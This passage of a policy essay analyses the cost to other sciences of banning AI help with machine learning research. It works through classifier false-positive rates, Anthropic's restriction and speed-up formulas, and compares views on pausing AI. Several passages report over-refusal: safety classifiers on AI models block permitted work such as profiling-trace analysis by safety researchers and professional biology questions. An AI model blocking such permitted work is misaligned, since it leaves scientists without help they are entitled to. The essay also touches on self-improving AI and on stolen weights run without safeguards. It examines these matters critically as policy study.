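where b is the base rate (the share of requests that are targets), s is the share of targets that the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. When b is very small, even a small f produces many mistakes for each correct flag.

Now suppose a government bans AI from helping with any machine learning research. Many more requests become targets, say 20,000 in the million. The boundary is also harder to draw because machine learning overlaps with statistics, data analysis and scientific programming, so the share of permitted requests wrongly flagged might rise to 1%. The classifier would then catch 18,000 targets, miss 2,000 and wrongly flag 9,800 permitted requests.

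| Invented case, per million requests | Targets | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule, 0.01% error rate | 200 | 180 | about 100 | 64% |
| Narrow rule, 1% error rate | 200 | 180 | about 10,000 | 2% |
| Ban on all machine learning research, 1% error rate | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |

The broad ban and the precise narrow rule have almost the same share of correct flags, because targets and errors are both 100 times as common under the ban. But the ban is about 98 times worse for people who send permitted requests, which a regulator who looked only at that share would miss.

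Hardly any of these mistakes would involve recipes or holiday plans, while a large share would affect scientists whose work looks like machine learning research. If these scientists sent 20,000 of the permitted requests and accounted for half of the false positives, the classifier would block 4,900 of their requests, or about a quarter, even though its overall error rate is only 1%.

Longer projects are more likely to run into a false positive. If each request has a probability f of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For an agent that sends 100 requests, this is about 1% at the lower error rate and 63% at the higher one. Real errors are not independent, since a project that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again. As a result, some laboratories would hardly notice the ban, while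 others would find the best model almost useless for their work.

A classifier's error rate measures how well it follows a rule, so even a perfect classifier could enforce a rule that does scientists a lot of harm. In September 2026, Anthropic counted biology and frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, yet it was still blocking much of professional biology. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus is in the restricted area, so blocking it counts as correct, however good the researcher's reasons. If a government banned all machine learning research and made no exception for science, blocking a biologist who invented a new network for labelling cells would also count as correct.

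### The ability stays with the developer

Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research. In a thread quoted by Willison, he proposed the opposite. To slow down self-improving AI, the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power.

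The claim about the frontier doesn't hold. A company slightly behind could use the best model to overtake its maker, and the frontier would advance without the old leader doing anything. The rule would then restrict the new leader and free the old one, and the two could keep overtaking each other. Howard's rule would keep competitors close together, which might be desirable for other reasons, but it would not stop AI from improving AI. (Howard does not want to stop it, and would prefer to open the process to as many people as possible.)

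Howard's complaint about Anthropic's own use of the model is stronger. Anthropic's stated concern about developers with weaker safeguards explains why it would restrict outsiders, but does not show that rapid progress within Anthropic is safe.

In June, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff, and that AI had not caused a lasting doubling of the company's pace of progress. On that view, the internal loop was not yet dangerous. But the same judgement weakens the case for restricting customers, because a model that had not doubled the pace at Anthropic would probably not have doubled it elsewhere, except perhaps at companies with fewer skilled people. METR's November estimate that the pace had roughly doubled on well-defined tasks further weakened Anthropic's defence.

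Anthropic has also used its full access to help other sciences. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. Scientists use these models to predict and design proteins and other large molecules. An internal research model did the work, which was the same general kind of engineering as speeding up the TriMul kernel. Anthropic is publishing the code.

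Biologists can therefore benefit from AI that is good at machine learning without direct access to it. An earlier design project used up to $10,000 of computing per target, which is more than most protein designers could afford. Faster models bring that cost down for everyone. But under this arrangement the company decides which tools to improve, and a laboratory that has written its own unusual model may have to use a weaker AI.

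The restriction controlled only what outsiders could get from the model, so none of this tests whether a model can be good at science without being good at machine learning research. Testing that would require changing how a model is trained.

The difference between blocking an ability and removing it matters most if somebody steals the weights, because the classifiers are separate programs and a thief could run the model without them. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-funded state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by theft. Stolen weights would also give that state the model's machine learning ability.

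### The commercial motive and the cost to safety research

Lambert saw the restriction on AI development as a way to protect Anthropic's lead. He accepted that the company was entitled to block questions about cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it had not used the same visible method for AI research. When Anthropic did so, Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust. Mowshowitz also called hiding the restriction a serious mistake, but he argued that a company may legitimately refuse to help competitors build frontier models, even if its motives are partly commercial.

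Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives because both would lead to nearly the same rule. If Anthropic cared only about developers with poor safeguards, it would want to exempt careful ones. The published rules contain no such exemption, which fits Lambert's suspicion. But the omission could also have a practical explanation, since a classifier cannot determine from a request for distributed training code how safely the customer will use the finished model.

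A restriction on one company's model loses much of its effect when competitors offer something better. In Anthropic's own comparison in November, its Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. An AI developer blocked by Anthropic could turn to one of those models, unless OpenAI and Google blocked the same requests. Scientists blocked by a false positive could switch too, which gives them some protection when the limit is voluntary. A law that applied to every company would remove this option for both groups.

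Safety researchers outside the large companies have a different complaint. Many of them train models to study how dangerous behaviour arises, which takes much of the same engineering as building commercial models. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments and is building a safety laboratory called Geodesic Research, reported running into Fable's restrictions on AI development. He said Fable started and monitored training runs without problems, but the classifiers flagged ambitious attempts to make the infrastructure faster, especially the analysis of profiling traces, which record what a graphics chip does from moment to moment.

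O'Brien did not yet know how much it mattered to get help from Opus instead, but thought this was the first time the restrictions might materially affect the laboratory's research. This is one person's experience, and it suggests that the restrictions burden part of the work but fall well short of blocking it completely. It is still relevant to other sciences, because anyone who wants to speed up a large neural network may need to study such traces. A biologist doing this for a protein model could run into the same restriction, even though Anthropic never meant to cover protein models.

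When users complain about false positives, Anthropic generally says that it is making the classifiers more precise and asks them to report wrongly blocked requests. That should help the biologist, whose code and data show that the model is for proteins. It may help O'Brien's laboratory less, because a safety researcher and a commercial competitor can send the same profiling trace with the same question, and Anthropic would have to know who was asking to treat them differently.

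## What a ban would cost other sciences

A ban on machine learning research by AI could slow other sciences in three ways. Some scientific projects need new machine learning methods, so the ban would slow them even if every classifier worked perfectly. Other projects are permitted but would lose help because the limit is imprecise. And if the ban works, every field would wait longer for better general models, however precisely lawmakers draw the line, because the ban's purpose is to slow the improvement of those models.

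### Projects that need new methods

Suppose a share s of a project's time goes into developing machine learning methods. AI makes this share b times as fast and the rest of the project a times as fast. A project that used to take one year then takes (1 − s)/a + s/b years, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s)/a + s/b)

Say the laboratory with half a million cells to label used to need 100 days, 20 of them for building and testing a classifier, so s is 0.2. If AI makes all the work five times as fast, the project takes 20 days. Under a full ban, b is 1, so the classifier still takes 20 days. The other work shrinks from 80 days to 16, so the total is 36 days and the speed-up is about 2.8. If a weaker fallback model makes the classifier work three times as fast, the total is just under 23 days and the speed-up is about 4.4.

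| Illustrative project, with a = 5 | s | No ban | Fallback model (b = 3) | Full ban (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running a finished model on new molecules | 0.02 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| building a cell classifier | 0.2 | 5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| designing a new network for proteins | 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The loss grows as AI gets better at everything else. If a rises to 20, the cell laboratory's speed-up under a full ban is only 4.2, and no further increase in a can raise it above 1/s, which is 5. A ban that seems to do little harm in its first year could therefore do much more later.

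The formula assumes that the laboratory has to do the same work in the same proportions as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a more flexible formula to study AI research itself. Extended to cover two different speed-ups, it becomes

[(1 − s) · a^(σ − 1) + s · b^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. With σ at 0, this is the formula above. With σ at 0.5, the cell laboratory's speed-up under a full ban is 3.2, and as σ approaches 1 it rises to 3.6, because the laboratory can partly make up for a worse classifier with, say, a cleaner experiment. Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5 in AI research, since Anthropic's output of code could hardly have grown so much otherwise. It may be lower for a biologist who simply has to label the cells.

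All the inputs in the table are invented, and nobody seems to have measured s, a or b for a natural science. The closest figures come from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That increase was counted directly, but research did not necessarily increase as much as code. Anthropic's staff also reported producing a median of four times as much in March 2026. Such reports can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa's third input, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, is an assumption based on asking people.

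Kwa uses the code count and that assumption to estimate that coding agents alone make a researcher at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive. If a were 2.5 for the cell laboratory too, a full ban would reduce its speed-up from 2.5 to 1.9, a much smaller loss than in the table. Counts of papers that use AI do not help much here, because they measure how many projects involve machine learning but not how much of each project's time it takes.

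### Permitted work that gets caught

An imprecise limit on machine learning research ability also makes a model less useful to other sciences. False positives interrupt permitted work, and a model that has lost some knowledge of statistics along with its knowledge of machine learning is worse at analysing experiments in any field.

Small losses of this kind add up because they affect so many projects. Suppose one project in twenty is like the cell laboratory's and the other nineteen involve no machine learning. A perfectly precise full ban adds 16 days to that one project, an average of 0.8 days per project across all twenty. Lowering a from 5 to 4.8 for everyone adds about the same average delay. A government could therefore do as much harm by slightly weakening AI for all scientists as by denying all AI help with new methods to the few who need them.

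The American order against Anthropic's top models in June 2026 shows how a restriction can affect fields it was not aimed at. Science|Business reports that Washington, citing cybersecurity, told the company to stop people who were not US citizens from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check who its users were, so it shut down access for everyone. Philippe Baptiste, the French research minister, said colleagues in mathematics had warned him that losing the model put their work at risk.

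Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, expects companies to start vetting users much as banks do. A laboratory might then lose access because it employs a Chinese postgraduate, which Salathé says would create "a sort of class division of researchers". An average value of a would not show that kind of loss.

### How fast general models improve

The slower improvement of general models is harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast they would have improved without a ban. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Some inventions bring years of progress at once. The Transformer alone reduced the requirement 7.2-fold, which is about two years of progress at that rate.

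If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. A university could then train what only a well-funded company can train now. But the draft treaty requires no monitoring of training runs below 10²² operations. Lawmakers therefore cannot keep the progress that would make strong models affordable for scientists without also making those models impossible to police.

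The threefold figure describes the years before AI did much of the research. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has since improved its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

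Other data also suggest an acceleration, but its size varies by measure. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length improve about two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which shows a much larger acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, so it may be a poor guide to progress in biology.

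Lower pretraining loss seems to help models in many fields. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most techniques for specific abilities merely harness the intelligence that comes from predicting a very large body of data. If that is right, a ban that slowed pretraining would slow progress in every science. But models can also improve without lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, among other things. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore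 leave scientists some of the gains and give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

A treaty that also capped computing power would set other sciences back further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. In the model, this progress is proportional to growth in computing power because investment in computing also produces better methods. The model assumes that software alone cannot drive a feedback loop, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a ban would set other sciences back if such a loop has begun.

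### How much science owes to better general models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says AI's gains in biology, physics and mathematics have been similar to its gains in coding, and he connects them to growth in computing power. He runs Anthropic, which sells general models. Individual results from 2026 are more mixed.

TTT-Discover's results in January came from a better way of using an existing model, gpt-oss-120b, which was far from the best available. Robin's search for an eye drug, published in May, used models from 2025 or earlier. Freezing general models at their 2025 level would not have prevented either result.

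Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 in June are better evidence for the value of new models. In the gene-therapy test, Mythos 5 avoided being misled by public data that had hurt the results of several earlier Claude models on the same task, so the difference came from the model. The mathematicians' complaint that month also suggests that the newest models mattered to them, because the order left older ones available. But the complaint comes from a minister's second-hand account, and nobody has measured how much work the mathematicians lost.

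On this evidence, a freeze would hurt scientists most in mathematics and in open-ended work that depends on judgement. It would hurt them less where they can score each solution, because a good search gets good results even with an ordinary model. No study seems to have measured more exactly how much the model and the search each contribute.

Scientists have also benefited from new training methods, such as the reasoning training behind DeepSeek-R1. People developed that kind of training before AI could do much research by itself. A 2023 ban on all machine learning research would probably have prevented it, but a ban only on such research done by AI would not have.

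### Reasons the loss may be smaller

In many sciences, laboratory work limits the pace of research. Suppose half of a project's time goes into growing cells and waiting for patients, which AI cannot speed up. Machine learning takes 10% and everything else takes 40%. If AI makes these last two parts five times as fast, the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. A full ban lowers this to about 1.5 times, a reduction of 12%. When there was no waiting, the same ban reduced the cell laboratory's speed-up by 44%.

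Data collection can hold research back in the same way. The Arq Foundation report discussed by Science|Business calls data, rather than computing power, "the central constraint for AI for science". Materials scientists have too few measurements to train good models, and some European start-ups want to build automated laboratories to collect more. A better language model would not supply them, though it might help scientists choose which to make. Mathematicians have no such delays, so a ban would affect them much sooner than it would affect people who run clinical trials.

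Scientists have also not yet made full use of the models they have. Antoine Bosselut, a language researcher at EPFL, says that Chinese open models generally fall short of American ones unless scientists add custom tools that let the models work as agents, and that most scientists do not have time to do this. Some tasks, such as summarising literature, do not usually need a leading model. Laboratories could probably gain from existing AI for years. This reduces the harm from a short ban more than the harm from one lasting decades, because laboratories would eventually make full use of the frozen models.

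A ban that applied only to AI would leave people free to improve the models. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If people working without AI kept the other 20%, the pace would fall from 2 times the earlier rate to 1.2 times. An ability that would have arrived in 12 months would then arrive in 20 months. If the current pace is instead 1.4 times the earlier rate, METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, the ability would arrive in less than 16 months.

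If AI kept speeding up its own development, these delays would be longer, but the ban would also prevent more of the danger it was aimed at. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

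People may also be responsible for more of the recent progress than METR's estimate suggests. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI's loss fell suddenly because the company fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once. The timing fits, since one of OpenAI's founders described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, OpenAI could have made much of this progress under a ban on AI researchers. However, the explanation covers only OpenAI, and METR's 80% estimate is for Anthropic.

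Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict research by people as well as by AI. It would also largely stop the human research that could make a ban less harmful to other sciences.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They think the loss is justified because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Governments already take strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and less deadly, for example in the nuclear industry. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

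In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but not stop it, even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he is well aware of the harm a delay can do. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

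Others think the delay itself would do more harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), based on the interests of people alive today, who will all die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting for these people. He still sees a case for a brief pause between building the system and fully deploying it.

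As a rough calculation, suppose better AI would prevent half of the about 60 million deaths each year, and a ban delays it by a year. The delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or 0.4% of the about 8 billion people alive. If we count only people alive today, the ban is justified when that year lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.5%.

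Each further year of delay has to pass the same test. Removing a 10% risk entirely would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost to 27 years of delay. On these numbers, Amodei's extra year or two is easy to justify if it does what he expects, while a halt of several decades is not. A much longer halt can be justified by someone who also counts the people who would be born in future centuries, or who thinks that slow trials would hold up the cures anyway, so that the delay would cause fewer deaths.

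The calculation also assumes that the ban works. If a secret project or an uncooperative state continued the research, other sciences would still be held back, but the risk would hardly fall. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might fail in this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, rather than being fixed, so a delay would be worth much less if they used it badly.

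Anthropic has adopted a small limit of this kind. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule does not restrict work in other sciences. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

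The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate and wants a complete stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to become dangerous. Six waiting periods of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six periods of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The actual delay could be shorter than these totals, since people and older models could keep improving AI during the waiting periods.
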